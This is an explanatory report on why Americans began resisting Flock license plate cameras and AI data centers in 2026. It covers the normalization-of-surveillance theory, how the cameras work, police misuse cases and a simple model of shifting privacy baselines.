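# Opposition to Flock cameras and AI data centers as a break in the normalization of surveillance

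## The essay and the two technologies it compares

In 2026, people in many American towns and cities organized against automated license plate readers (ALPRs) and AI data centers. An ALPR is a camera system that photographs passing vehicles, reads their plates, and stores the time and place in a searchable database. Opponents of the cameras directed most of their anger at Flock Safety, the leading vendor. An AI data center is a large building full of computers that train and run AI models, and it uses a lot of electricity and often a lot of water. Opponents of the two technologies filed lawsuits, lobbied legislators, and protested, and some vandalized cameras.

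In *Americans Shrugged Off Surveillance. Then Came Flock and Data Centers*, Selinger and Ramjee (2026) ask why resistance formed around Flock cameras and AI data centers. They find this puzzling because Americans had already given up a great deal of privacy and autonomy to technology companies, and had mostly complained for a while and then shrugged. Tech Policy Press, an online publication about technology and democracy, published the essay on September 17. Evan Selinger is a philosopher at the Rochester Institute of Technology and co-wrote some of the privacy research the essay draws on. Divya Ramjee works on technology policy at the same university.

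Data centers have existed for decades, and plate readers have been used in the United States since the late 1990s, according to *Statement of Chad A. Marlow* (Marlow, 2026), Senate testimony on behalf of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Crawford (2025), the author of a technology newsletter, remembers plate readers spreading through most American cities for years with little objection. When controversy arose, local governments waited for attention to fade, then kept the data longer and shared it more widely. Any explanation therefore has to cover both why people objected so little for years and why that changed.

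### Salience and normalization

Selinger and Ramjee's short answer is salience, meaning how noticeable a harm is to people and how much it weighs in their judgment. Scholars and activists had long warned about plate readers. They think those warnings changed little because the cameras, like the data centers, were not yet visible enough to make people less willing to tolerate the harm.

Taken alone, this answer doesn't explain why the harms became noticeable when they did. It would also be circular if the only evidence that a harm is salient were that people protest against it. The explanation needs separate evidence that the harms were salient, such as more hardware on the street or more news coverage before the protests began.

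Selinger and Ramjee also ask why these harms stood out. They start with the most common explanation, which they call aggrieved populism, meaning resentment of a powerful tech industry and of the government that supports it. They think it describes the mood well but does not fully explain why people noticed these harms in particular, so they turn to normalization to explain the rest.

Normalization of surveillance is the process by which people come to treat surveillance as ordinary and stop objecting to it. The essay lists three features of this process. First, people get used to a technology by deciding that its immediate benefit is a fair trade for a harm that is abstract or spread thinly over everyone. Second, the level of surveillance they are now used to becomes the baseline against which they judge new proposals, and from that baseline they give immediate, concrete drawbacks more weight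 than distant, abstract benefits. Third, each small loss of privacy they accept, which the essay calls a "nick", makes them less sensitive to how such losses add up.

People stay quiet about surveillance because they readily trade privacy for convenience and grow numb to small losses of it. They also give extra weight to concrete harms, which can explain why they start to object. Most people accept a vague future risk in exchange for the convenience a phone app offers today. With a new camera on the road to work, the intrusion is immediate and the benefit is a general promise of public safety.

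Selinger and Ramjee apply the idea to Flock in roughly this way. Cameras multiplied quickly along roads, near shops and sometimes close to homes, and the hardware made a larger network visible. They argue that the promised safety looked small beside the documented cases of police misusing the system. Marlow describes a slower change. Vendors mostly sold the cameras to one local police department at a time, so the national network grew "slowly and silently" until it was too big to miss. Visibility matters in both accounts, but a sudden jolt would show up differently in polls and in the timing of protests than slow growth past some threshold.

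### How a Flock camera works

Automated license plate readers began in the United Kingdom in the mid-1970s as an aid to terrorism investigations, according to Seets's review for the Pew Research Center, *What We Know* (2026). American police now use them to gather intelligence and evidence and to identify possible suspects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use of Automated License Plate Readers* (2026). Large agencies adopted them first. Every police department serving more than a million residents reported using plate readers in 2020, compared with nearly 22 percent of all departments, according to federal survey tables cited by the Congressional Research Service. Nearly 90 percent of sheriffs' offices with 500 or more deputies used them, compared with 20 percent of all sheriffs' offices.

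Flock entered this market in 2017. *A Flock of Problems with Mass Surveillance* (De Dora and Villegas Bravo, 2026) describes it as a Georgia company that markets plate readers, video surveillance and gunfire locators to police and homeowners' associations. De Dora and Villegas Bravo work for the advocacy groups Access Now and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. The cameras run on solar power and send data over the mobile phone network, so a crew can install one quickly, without burying cables.

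When a vehicle passes, the camera takes roughly six to 12 still images, according to a ZDNET passage that beSpacific reproduces. Software then reads the plate, and the system adds the time and location so police can search the record or map it. *How an Automatic License Plate Recognition System Works* (Lieberman, 2026), on Flock's website, describes this sequence.

The software also records a description of the car itself, which Flock calls a Vehicle Signature. *Vehicle Recognition Software for Investigation-grade LPR* (Lieberman, 2026) lists make, body type, color, decals, bumper stickers, roof racks, toolboxes, temporary plates and missing plates among the features it covers. The description is meant to let an investigator find a car when a witness remembers only a dark SUV with a roof rack. It also means that a car stays in the database even if its plate is covered or swapped, and that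 investigators can search for a political bumper sticker.

All of this goes to a cloud system, where customers can wait for an alert or search past records.

Alerts come from hotlists, which are lists of plates that police or other customers want to find. Flock Safety (2023) explains that the cameras check plates against the FBI's National Crime Information Center, with daily updates, and that customers can add their own lists. When a listed car passes, the customer gets a notice in real time. Flock's chief executive, Langley (2026), says in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* that the system first matches both the plate and the issuing state and drops low-confidence reads. An officer is then supposed to confirm the plate by eye before acting.

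Flock publishes two accuracy figures that are easy to confuse. Lieberman gives over 96 percent for character recognition, which covers plate reading in general. Langley gives fewer than nine errors per million alerts, a much better figure, but it covers only alerts and counts only the errors that someone noticed and reported.

Searching past records used to require at least part of a license plate or a set of vehicle traits. In February 2025, Flock Safety (2025) announced FreeForm, which searches both plate readers and video cameras using ordinary language such as "blue SUV with a racing stripe." On Flock Safety's product page, *Flock FreeForm*, one customer describes narrowing as many as 6,000 hits to three cars with one click. Flock said at the launch that a moderation policy would prevent invasive searches, but 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found at least hundreds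 of police searches for people, including one for a "person on skateboard."

Lieberman says the system tracks cars rather than people, because the plate data carries no names or addresses and the readers have no facial recognition. That describes what the camera records, but De Dora and Villegas Bravo point out that customers can buy integrations that link a plate to an agency's other records, and that officers can download footage and run it through separate facial recognition software. The ACLU of Maine adds that Flock planned to connect its system to commercial data brokers and advertised the ability to "jump from LPR to person." Even without these tools, police can look up a plate's registered owner.

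Sharing turns local cameras into a network. De Dora and Villegas Bravo report Flock's position that no giant national database exists, because each customer owns its data and decides whether to share it. The ACLU of Maine says that Flock holds the readings on its own servers and that the police chief of a very small town can search across the country. Both descriptions can be true, because a department can own its data while letting others search it. If the local department has switched sharing on, that search access matters more to a driver than who owns the data. A department may share data, even with a federal agency, without telling the public. In August 2026 Langley announced a filter that lets a city open its cameras to outside agencies for some offenses, such as vehicle theft, and close them for others, such as immigration enforcement.

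How long the records last depends on the customer. From its founding until August 2026, Flock's default was 30 days. Langley then cut it to seven and added an Evidence Mode, which preserves data for an active investigation beyond that limit. Existing customers keep their current periods unless they choose to change them, and police can export data before it expires. The ACLU of South Dakota called the change a possible step in the right direction, but said the new default is still far longer than the 48 hours the ACLU recommends. It added that much would depend on how broadly Evidence Mode saves data. Retention can be far longer under other arrangements. Crawford describes an American city that keeps plate data for a full year and, in some districts, has readers at every intersection with traffic lights.

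Flock tightened its rules for users at the same time. A previously optional audit tool will become mandatory by January 1, 2027. Fortune (2026) reports that the tool will lock out police users whose searches look abnormal until their agency has reviewed the searches. Searches will also require a case code, except in emergencies.

### How large the network is

Flock reports having more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states and making more than 20 billion vehicle scans a month. Senator Josh Hawley cited both figures to the company when he opened an inquiry, according to *Chairman Hawley Investigates AI-Powered Flock Cameras Amidst Privacy Concerns*, from his office. Marlow calculates that this is about 57 scans a month for every person in America, or nearly two a day. Each camera scans an average of about 5,500 vehicles a day. When the ACLU first examined Flock in 2022, the company reported having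 cameras in 1,400 cities and scanning only a little over a billion vehicles a month.

Some other published counts for 2026 are lower. Sherman (2026), in *The Staggering Number Of Flock Cameras That Dot US Highways*, reported 104,883 Flock cameras in September, and Seets reported more than 100,000 in November. Others are higher, such as the figure of about 140,000 that Jennings (2026) reported in September in *Where Flock cameras and other license plate readers are watching*.

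The estimates differ mostly because people count different things in different ways. The 140,000 figure includes plate readers of every make. Rawlins-Wilson (2026) reports in *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* that in August the volunteer project DeFlock had mapped 133,607 readers, of which 82 percent, or about 110,000, were Flock's. No official count exists, and neither Flock nor its competitors publish camera locations, so outsiders rely on maps made by volunteers. These maps miss unreported cameras and may include some that cities have already removed. The total also changes as some cities install cameras and others remove them.

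Volunteers would probably find fewer cameras than the company has, and a company that sells access to a network also has a reason to quote a generous number. Flock sells video cameras as well, and it is not always clear whether reporters who write "cameras" mean only plate readers. A figure between 100,000 and 120,000 seems fair for the second half of the year, but the top figure should not be used to judge recent growth. WHMI's *Flock Safety Instituting New Privacy Measures in Response to Backlash* (2026) gave more than 119,000 in August. *120,000 Plate Readers* (2026), from the campaign site DeFlock The USA, still gave 120,000 on December 5, in an article about a reported staff cut at Flock. Either the network had nearly stopped growing or people were repeating an old number.

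The cameras are spread unevenly. Harris County, Texas, which contains Houston, has more than 4,000 plate readers on the map Jennings used. Most counties have fewer than 50, and many have none on record. If opposition depends on people noticing cameras near their homes, it should be stronger in some places than in others, which is testable.

The Pew review helps separate what outsiders can establish from what they have to take on trust. Outsiders can establish the rough number and location of the cameras, although Seets had to take them from OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers edit. The benefits are harder to establish. Seets reports Flock's estimate that its cameras helped with more than a million police investigations in 2025. Langley makes the larger claim that the technology helps solve more than a million crimes a year. Neither number shows how many of those cases police would have solved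 without the cameras. Information about how agencies use the cameras is also incomplete. Langley counts more than 1,500 agencies that have published a page with their policies and search activity, but publishing one is optional and thousands of agencies take part in sharing.

### What an AI data center is

A data center holds rows of computers that store and process information for users elsewhere. Those built for AI are packed with specialized chips that draw far more power than ordinary servers. Nearly all of that power becomes heat, which operators must remove with fans, chillers or water. Diesel or gas generators provide backup power if the grid fails. Technology companies and officials often call the sites campuses. *Data Centers Are Not “Campuses”*, in The New Republic, objects to the word, citing a site in Ashburn, Virginia, where cooling fans cover the roof and generators stand below.

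The largest data center projects are on the scale of heavy industry. Harvard Design Magazine's *Minimal Viable Project Architecture* describes the Stratos Project, about 60 buildings planned on 40,000 acres in a rural Utah valley. At its projected capacity, it would use about 9 gigawatts of electricity, twice what all of Utah uses now. Most data centers are far smaller, but the magazine does not treat Stratos as an outlier among the projects of early 2026.

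The main local resources a data center uses are electricity, water and land. Its neighbors get some tax revenue, construction work and a fairly small number of permanent jobs, but also noise and possibly higher utility bills if the local utility has to build new lines and power plants.

Such a project in the United States depends on decisions by several bodies. A town or county usually decides on the use of the land, often after a public hearing, a utility has to agree to supply the power, and state agencies issue environmental permits. In June 2026, hundreds of people came to a planning board hearing in Tonawanda, New York, to oppose a data center on the site of a closed coke plant. States can also intervene. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had spent years inviting the industry in. Waldman (2026) reports in *Big tech has itself to blame for the data center backlash* that Abbott paused permits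 for new data centers until regulators could audit the effects on the grid, the water supply and local communities.

Flock cameras have mostly gone up with little public input, as The Nation (2026) notes, and a camera on a pole does not ordinarily need a zoning hearing. As a result, many residents learned about the cameras after installation, while data centers often have a public hearing where residents can object.

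### Why the comparison needs an argument

A Flock camera is used to monitor people, or at least their cars, while a data center is mainly industrial infrastructure. Selinger and Ramjee acknowledge that opponents have a range of motives. Fear that police will trace a trip to a clinic is not obviously the same concern as fear of a higher electricity bill.

The essay was not the first to link opposition to Flock cameras with opposition to AI data centers. Reason's *A tale of two tech panics* (2026) treated them as simultaneous revolts three weeks earlier, and Pressing Issues' *What the Flock?* also sets the two movements side by side. The American Prospect connects them more directly, on the grounds that data centers run AI and police increasingly use AI to track people. That is generally true, but it is a weak reason to link Flock with the data center building boom. *Flock is not the reason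 for more data centers* (Sidhu, 2026), a social media post by a Flock executive, says that all of the company's plate reads use less than 0.1 percent of one data center, in a country with more than 4,000. The estimate comes from an interested party and the post doesn't show how it was calculated, but even if it were a hundred times too low, plate reading would account for a trivial share of the demand.

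Selinger and Ramjee rely instead on a shared psychology, in which harms that people had tolerated became too noticeable to tolerate any longer. The harms need not be alike for this explanation to work, but people must already have been used to both technologies. Millions of Americans had got used to plate readers after driving past them for years, but most of them had probably never lived near a large data center or given one much thought. A town that fights its first proposed data center may simply be reacting to something unfamiliar, and in that case its opposition is poor evidence that people can stop accepting surveillance they had come to treat as normal.

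## How people get used to being watched

Selinger and Ramjee base their account of normalization on an earlier law review article, *Privacy Nicks* (Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan, 2024). Woodrow Hartzog is a law professor, and Johanna Gunawan was a doctoral student in computer science at the time. The three try to explain why surveillance keeps growing in the United States even as privacy law gets stronger. They argue that the law mostly acts against large intrusions, while people get used to small ones, which add up.

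### Nicks and chops

In the article, a nick is a use of technology that reduces privacy slightly, by making more information about people known or used, with little risk of immediate harm. A chop reduces privacy enough to create a significant, immediate and unreasonable risk. Facial recognition can be either, depending on how it is used. A summer camp that uses it to find campers in photos for their parents commits a nick, since parents already expect the staff to watch the children closely. A stalker who uses a face search app to identify a stranger commits a chop.

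Hartzog and his coauthors suggest telling them apart by how much cheaper the technology makes it to watch people, how far it departs from what people expect, how much power it gives the watcher, and how many people it affects. A chop tends to score higher on each.

Their main example of a chop is Clearview AI, a company that collected more than three billion photos from the web and gave police a tool for matching faces to names. The tool made identification much easier and gave police a new power over a huge number of people, few of whom imagined such a database existed. Most people learned of it from a newspaper investigation in January 2020. Clearview later claimed that the database had grown to ten billion images, but Hartzog and colleagues do not count that growth as part of the chop, because they think a chop must happen within a limited period.

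Amazon's Ring doorbell camera is harder to classify. It made video of the street cheap to collect and gave police a new source of footage, and Amazon sold more than 1.4 million of the devices in 2020 alone. By those measures it looks like a chop. The article still treats it as a nick because it spread gradually among people who already knew security cameras from banks and shops, so the distinction depends largely on pace.

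Flock is hard to classify as a nick or a chop. A single plate reader looks like a nick. *Flock is different*, from the cryptocurrency policy group Coin Center, says that taking one picture of a plate in public is almost certainly not a search under existing law. But police who "use Flock" may also keep a record of every passing vehicle, search the whole database for a car that fits a description, or reconstruct someone's movements from several jurisdictions' data. Those uses look more like a chop, although the network behind them took years to build, much as Ring's did. The four questions don't settle the matter, because Hartzog and his coauthors call them rough heuristics and allow that something can be a nick even if it scores high on some of them. It would be circular to call Flock a chop because people resisted it.

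The same technology can also be a minor intrusion for one person and a serious one for another. Someone who buys a fitness tracker may see only the benefits, while people the police already watch closely have more to fear from new sensors. *Surveillance Normalization* (2023), a law review article, warns that normalizing state surveillance has dire implications for racialized communities, which already face more criminal surveillance and higher rates of arrest. Plate readers are unusual because they record every car that passes, which puts many people who had rarely felt watched by the police into a police database. This may help explain why the opposition reached beyond the groups that surveillance usually harms.

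### Obscurity and the legal loop

Part of what people lose through nicks is obscurity, the protection they have when information about them takes too much time, money or labor to find or understand. A police officer could always stand at a junction and write down license plates, but no department could afford to do that at every junction all day. Drivers had this protection without having to think about it. *Regulating Real-world Surveillance* gives the similar example of celebrities, who relied on walls and distance to keep photographers away until better equipment overcame both. California then passed a law against that kind of intrusion.

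Hartzog and his coauthors see California's response as the exception. They draw on the legal scholar Harry Surden, who argues that practical limits on surveillance can protect people almost as well as legal rights do. Lawmakers easily overlook these limits because they are unwritten, and nobody needs a law while they hold. When technology removes a limit, people lose its protection, and often no law replaces it.

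The law can then make the loss worse. American courts often ask whether a person had a "reasonable expectation of privacy," a test that comes from the Supreme Court case Katz v. United States (1967). People's expectations depend partly on what they are used to, so as surveillance spreads, they expect less privacy. The test then protects less, more surveillance becomes legal, and expectations fall again. The legal scholar Anthony Amsterdam pointed out in 1974 that a government could lower everyone's expectations just by announcing on television every half hour that it had put them all under surveillance.

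In Kyllo v. United States (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that police had searched a home when they scanned it with a thermal imager, a device not "in general public use." Justice Stevens objected in dissent that this protection would disappear as the device became common and the threat to privacy grew.

In *Social Norms in Fourth Amendment Law*, Tokson and Waldman find that courts tend to make two mistakes about social norms. They treat some norms as permanently settled, even when those norms are out of date. They also often wait for norms about new technology to form before ruling, which gives up their chance to influence those norms. Hartzog and his coauthors quote Tokson and Waldman's warning that courts may compare a new tool only with the one before it, so each upgrade looks minor.

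Privacy law also looks for a concrete harm to a particular person, treats much of what people do in public as something they have agreed to expose, and usually judges each intrusion separately. These rules put drivers in a weak position. In United States v. Knotts (1983), the Supreme Court said people traveling on public roads have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements from one place to another.

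Courts tend to protect privacy less as people come to expect less of it, but not always. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argues that when a new tool greatly expands police power, judges tend to strengthen constitutional protection to restore the earlier balance. Hartzog and his coauthors think judges can't do this under the current rules. That seems too strong, because in Carpenter v. United States (2018), which they cite, the Supreme Court extended protection to cell phone location records even though cell phones had been common for years.

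### Why being watched comes to seem normal

The article lists seven economic, legal and social causes of normalization:

- Governments and companies have strong incentives to watch people.
- Surveillance tools keep getting cheaper to upgrade.
- Privacy law has large gaps, and in the United States it tends to limit how organizations use data more than whether they collect it.
- Secrecy keeps the public poorly informed.
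- The harms fall disproportionately on marginalized groups, whom the majority seldom considers.
- Emergencies justify temporary measures that then become permanent.
- Vendors and other advocates make the immediate benefits easier to see than the long-term harms.

An example adapted from the legal scholar Eugene Volokh shows the effect of falling costs. A town installs ordinary security cameras, with the support of some residents who would never have voted for facial recognition. Some years later, facial recognition is a cheap upgrade, and its opponents have to argue against adding it to cameras the town already owns. Hartzog and his coauthors think Americans would probably have rejected the two technologies if they had arrived together.

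Other causes are psychological. Research on the mere exposure effect suggests that people come to like things more just by encountering them repeatedly. They may even prefer a stranger they have sat beside in silence to one who sat across the room. A related finding, the illusory truth effect, is that people become more likely to believe a false claim when they hear it repeatedly.

Through habituation, people see cameras so often that they stop thinking about them. They may then come to favor surveillance because it seems normal. In experiments by Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe, people's sense of what is normal depended partly on how common a thing was and partly on how good they thought it was. Surveillance could therefore seem more normal just by spreading. People also tend to feel better about things they consider normal, even things they object to morally.

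Rationalization can ease the discomfort people may feel when they go against their values by continuing to use a service they distrust. They may decide that the service is harmless, or that privacy is overrated. The article's main example is Facebook. Users often hear that privacy is already dead, which makes it easier to decide that they may as well enjoy the benefits of being watched.

Some of these causes fit plate readers better than others. Someone who drives past the same camera every day may well stop noticing it. Rationalization is less likely, because drivers didn't choose the cameras and have no decision to defend. Drivers also were never asked to accept the cameras in exchange for a personal benefit, which is a problem for the 2026 essay's claim that people get used to a technology by judging its benefits worth the harm. Residents may have been quiet about plate readers for years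 because they didn't notice them or didn't know what the cameras could do.

The evidence for the psychological part of the theory is also indirect. Hartzog and his coauthors say that longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time, would be ideal but will take time to conduct. They also say it remains unclear whether routine surveillance makes people favor it, how common the effect is, and whether it carries over from one setting to another.

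They argue that lawmakers should act before the evidence is conclusive, because by then normalization may have gone too far. That is a reasonable argument for caution, but the psychology is still uncertain, since most of the experiments they cite did not study surveillance. A better test would be to interview residents before plate readers arrived and each year afterward, and compare them with people in a similar town without the cameras.

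### When people accept surveillance and when they resist

*Privacy Nicks* mainly explains why people accept surveillance. Selinger and Ramjee also need to explain why people sometimes stop accepting it. Their essay describes three aspects of normalization. Two come from *Privacy Nicks*: people accept abstract harms in exchange for immediate benefits, and they grow numb to small losses. The third is the new baseline, from which people give concrete new harms more weight than abstract benefits.

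For this claim, the essay links to a psychology paper that appears to be Trope and Liberman's *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010). The theory concerns how people think about things outside their direct experience, which can be distant in time, space or likelihood, or because they involve people unlike oneself. According to *From the perspective of the Construal Level Theory*, people picture distant things in abstract terms and near things in concrete detail. Thinking about something in concrete terms can also make it feel closer. A news story about the arrest of one innocent driver could therefore make the risk feel near to someone who lives far from any camera.

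This supports only part of the essay's claim. The theory, as summarized there, describes how people picture costs and benefits. It doesn't establish that a concrete cost will outweigh an abstract benefit, or that people who feel a harm is close will do something about it. Climate researchers have studied the second question, because many hoped that people would do more about climate change if it felt less remote. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior*, a study of hikers affected by wildfires, reports little evidence that making climate change feel closer works on its own, and notes that many of the supporting findings are only correlations. Salience may be necessary for a protest movement, but it is probably not enough.

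The essay's predictions depend on whether the benefits and harms are concrete or abstract. It directly covers only clear acceptance and clear resistance, so the other two cells in this table are extrapolations.

| | Abstract or distant harm | Immediate, concrete harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Immediate, concrete benefit** | Acceptance: shoppers skip the checkout line in a store that tracks them with cameras and sensors. | Uncertain: a plate reader helps one resident recover a stolen car and leads police to stop another by mistake. |
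| **Abstract or distant benefit** | Probably indifference: police keep plate records that few residents know about. | Resistance: a household expects higher electricity bills from a data center that is supposed to help the national economy. |

The same camera can belong in different cells for different people. A driver who got a stolen car back has had a concrete benefit, while a neighbor may have seen only a new pole and a promise of less crime. If the theory is right, a survey should find that recent victims of car theft object less than other residents of the same town, and that people who know someone police stopped by mistake object more.

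The essay also doesn't resolve a tension between its claims. Desensitization should make people object less as surveillance grows, but giving more weight to new, concrete harms should make them object more. Which effect is stronger may depend on how large each new step is and how quickly the next one follows.

### An illustration with numbers

A small model, with invented numbers and units, shows how this could work. Suppose surveillance in a town grows in equal steps, and a resident objects whenever it exceeds her baseline, the level she is used to, by more than 2 units. Between steps, her baseline rises halfway to the current level.

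With steps of 1 unit, the gap is 1 after the first step. Half of that gap closes before the next step adds 1, bringing it to 1.5. The gap then grows to 1.75 and 1.875, approaching 2 but never passing it. The resident never objects. After 20 steps she lives with 20 units more surveillance than she started with, an increase she would have rejected if it had come in a single step.

With steps of 1.5 units, the gap is 1.5 after the first step and 2.25 after the second, so she objects after a total rise in surveillance of only 3 units. In general, the gap after *n* steps of size *s* is 2*s*(1 − 1/2ⁿ), which approaches 2*s*. Steps larger than 1 unit therefore eventually lead her to object, while smaller steps never do.

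The time between steps matters as much as their size. If the town keeps the steps at 1.5 units but waits twice as long between them, the resident has time to close three quarters of the gap instead of half.

| Step | Gap with steps of 1 unit | Gap with steps of 1.5 units | Gap with steps of 1.5 units and twice the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.25 (objects) | 1.88 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2.63 (objects) | 1.97 |
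| 4 | 1.88 | 2.81 (objects) | 1.99 |

In the last column, the gap again approaches 2 but does not pass it. A town could install the same cameras and meet no objection if it installed them slowly enough. If people behave this way, Flock's rapid growth could be enough to explain why its cameras met opposition when older plate readers had not.

Paying more attention to cameras can have the same effect as installing them faster. If news coverage makes each 1-unit step feel like 1.5 units, the resident objects at the second step even though the cameras are going up at the same pace. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know when the cameras went up in each town and when residents started hearing about them.

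*Privacy Nicks* lists secrecy as a cause of normalization. Secrecy does help surveillance spread without opposition, but people cannot get used to something they don't know about. Suppose the town takes ten 1-unit steps in secret and a newspaper then reveals them. The resident's baseline has not moved, so she faces a gap of 10 units at once. Something like this happened with Clearview AI. It may have happened with plate readers too, since a driver can be used to a box on a pole and still be shocked to learn that police in another state can search its records.

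The model also implies that objections can fade while the cameras stay. If the town stops after the second 1.5-unit step, the gap of 2.25 soon shrinks to about 1.13 and the resident no longer objects. The model doesn't account for people who have joined a campaign or lost trust in the police, and who might keep objecting long after the novelty has worn off.

### The forecast about license plate readers

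According to the 2024 article, security cameras had once seemed "wildly invasive" but had become unremarkable, and plate readers were on pace for a similar path of "widespread deployment" even though people were pushing back against them.

The forecast about deployment has come true. Flock says more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies use its technology, according to Kuo's *Gouging the Eyes of Big Brother* (2026). The comparison with security cameras also implied that people would come to accept plate readers, and that prediction looks much less accurate. De Dora and Villegas Bravo reported in September 2026 that more than 130 cities had ended their contracts with Flock under public pressure.

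For a time, even the implied forecast seemed correct. The pushback the article referred to was reported in 2019, and Crawford recalled in late 2025 that people in one part of the country seemed to have completely forgotten the controversy over plate readers until Flock revived it. A theory of normalization has to explain both why people apparently lost interest, as this one predicts, and why they became interested again.

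The article also concluded that a slow and irreversible loss of privacy was inevitable unless the law confronted nicks: "We are on track to tolerate everything." Selinger and Ramjee argue that opposition to Flock cameras and AI data centers shows normalization is not inevitable.

The two positions are compatible in one sense. The 2024 article warned of a slippery slope if the law failed to act, an outcome it expected but thought people could still prevent. It recommended banning the most dangerous practices outright, because a ban protects people no matter how used to surveillance they have become. Residents who get a city to remove its cameras are doing something close to what the article recommended.

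The essay still revises an important part of the earlier theory. The 2024 article describes a cycle in which nicks make people more tolerant, so they resist the next chop less, and that chop becomes the baseline for further nicks. It also warns that surveillance will gradually deprive people of the ability to resist through democratic means. In that account, help has to come from lawmakers and judges. But in 2026, after years of nicks, much of the pressure came from the public.

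The theory can accommodate this opposition if resistance depends on how far a new intrusion exceeds the baseline. People could then tolerate many small losses of privacy and still rebel against a large one. But the claim that each loss meets less resistance than the last would be wrong, or at best a tendency with exceptions. The legal loop might also run in reverse. If public anger raises expectations of privacy, courts that follow those expectations should protect more privacy.

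It is too early to say whether the loss of privacy is irreversible. Cities can remove cameras within months, but people's expectations of privacy may take much longer to recover. People have also been more accepting of recent smart glasses than they were of Google Glass, which provoked a backlash.

### Resignation instead of acceptance

Another explanation is that many people never accepted surveillance. In 2019 the communication scholars Nora Draper and Joseph Turow described "digital resignation," in which people want control over their data but put up with its collection because resisting seems futile. Resigned people look much like people who have stopped caring, because both groups keep using services that collect their data without protesting.

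Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge that apparent indifference to surveillance might be a façade, and that it is reasonable for people who lack a meaningful choice to accept stoically what they cannot control. They mostly treat resignation as something that comes with getting used to surveillance, but the two can develop separately. For example, a person may have disliked plate readers from the first day and said nothing because the city council had already signed the contract.

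Some of the essay's language fits resignation better than habituation. Selinger and Ramjee say that Americans "complain and shrug" from one backlash against technology to the next. People who no longer mind something don't usually complain about it. If most Americans were resigned, the events of 2026 were not much of a break in normalization. Their opinion of surveillance would have stayed the same, and they would only have changed their minds about whether objecting could work.

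If people had got used to surveillance, surveys from before the revolt should show little concern about it, and opposition should start after a jump in the number of cameras or in news about their harms. If people were instead resigned to surveillance, the same surveys should show a lot of concern but little hope of changing anything. Opposition should then spread when people see that it can succeed, for example after a neighboring city cancels its contract, even where no new cameras have gone up.

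Some people may be resigned to surveillance while others accept it, and the same person may do each at different times. Resignation can turn into real acceptance, because someone who feels unable to escape surveillance has a motive to decide that it isn't so bad. How often this happens is unknown because the long-term studies are lacking here too. It matters for the essay's argument because a resigned person needs only a reason for hope to oppose surveillance, while someone who really accepts it has to change their mind first.

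## How Flock cameras became a public issue

Plate readers drew local objections before Flock existed. In 2013 the police in Albuquerque, New Mexico, mounted readers on patrol cars and on the trailers that show drivers their speed, and stored the records for six months. Crawford, who once served on an oversight commission there, recalls that the ACLU and residents pressed the city until the department cut the period to 14 days, though it kept the readers.

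The ACLU published an early warning about Flock itself in 2022. It cited emails obtained by the news site Vice showing that Flock worked with police to get favorable media coverage and helped write their press releases. Officers also appeared in Flock's promotional videos. So some of what residents first heard about the cameras came from Flock through the police.

Meanwhile, agencies that adopted Flock were quickly adding cameras. Among those that adopted it between 2017 and 2023, the median agency had six cameras in its first month and 23 after a year, according to West (2026), in *ALPRs and Vehicle Theft*. People who learned about the cameras did not always object. According to Northeastern University's *What’s behind the Flock camera controversy?*, a resident of Framingham, Massachusetts, wasn't immediately concerned when she learned that her police department used them. She thought of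 them as one more tool for catching criminals.

The Nation reported nearly 90,000 Flock cameras in April 2026, and most counts from that summer were above 100,000. Their number had been growing for years, so growth alone doesn't explain why the cameras became a national issue when they did.

### Immigration and abortion searches

In 2025 the news site 404 Media obtained records showing that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations, was benefiting from Flock searches (ACLU of Maine). By August the finding had received wide attention, according to Stanley (2025), an ACLU policy analyst. In some cases officers used the data for immigration enforcement without the local government's consent, according to Anderson (2026) in the NPR report *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras*. A city could therefore be helping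 with deportations through cameras it had bought to catch car thieves.

The same year, a sheriff's deputy in Texas searched 83,000 plate readers for a woman who had allegedly had a medication abortion. Her abusive partner had requested the search, according to the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026). A search that wide is local news in many places. In late August 2026, a public radio station in Columbus, Ohio, was still reporting that the city's cameras had been included.

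Both stories revealed what police elsewhere could do with the cameras' records, which drivers could not have guessed from seeing the cameras.

### Officers who tracked former partners

The first known cases of officers using Flock to follow people they had dated did not set off a national backlash. A police lieutenant in Kechi, Kansas, tracked his estranged wife in 2022 and pleaded guilty to stalking. A year later, the police chief of Sedgwick, Kansas, resigned after searching more than 200 times for his ex-girlfriend and her new boyfriend. In a six-month investigation, CBS News verified two stalking cases in Kansas and more than a dozen wrongful stops and other misuses around the country.

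Public search logs helped make Flock cameras a public issue. Flock keeps a record of searches, and some local governments release theirs. A website called HaveIBeenFlocked.com collects the released logs so that drivers can look up their own plates. In Milwaukee, two people used it to learn that an officer had searched for them nearly 180 times in two months. He had been dating one of them, and the other was that person's ex. A Washington Post reporter noticed odd patterns in the logs, which led to the arrest of an officer in Georgetown, Indiana. Reporters at TCPalm, a Florida news outlet, found similar patterns in a sheriff's office's audit data. A deputy there had allegedly searched 300 times for a woman he wanted to date.

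*The Flock surveillance cameras debate* (Saul, 2026) cites an August 2, 2026 Washington Post report that at least 50 officers had been charged with or accused of misusing plate readers. Much of the abuse came to light because the system logs how officers use it, whereas an officer who tails an ex-girlfriend in a patrol car leaves much less evidence for a reporter to find.

### From a Super Bowl advertisement to national news

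In February 2026 Amazon's Ring ran a Super Bowl advertisement about using its doorbell cameras to find lost pets. Many viewers thought the cameras could be used to find people too. Senator Ed Markey said so on social media, and one commenter complained that the company had used pets to make constant AI tracking look harmless. Ring had been planning to connect its system to Flock's, but it soon announced that the two companies had canceled the plan. The New American, a conservative magazine, quotes Ring's explanation that the work would have taken "significantly more time and resources than anticipated." The timing makes it doubtful that this was the only reason.

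The episode brought the idea of a searchable camera network to a huge audience and linked Flock's name to a product that millions of people had at their front doors. It revealed nothing new about how police used Flock.

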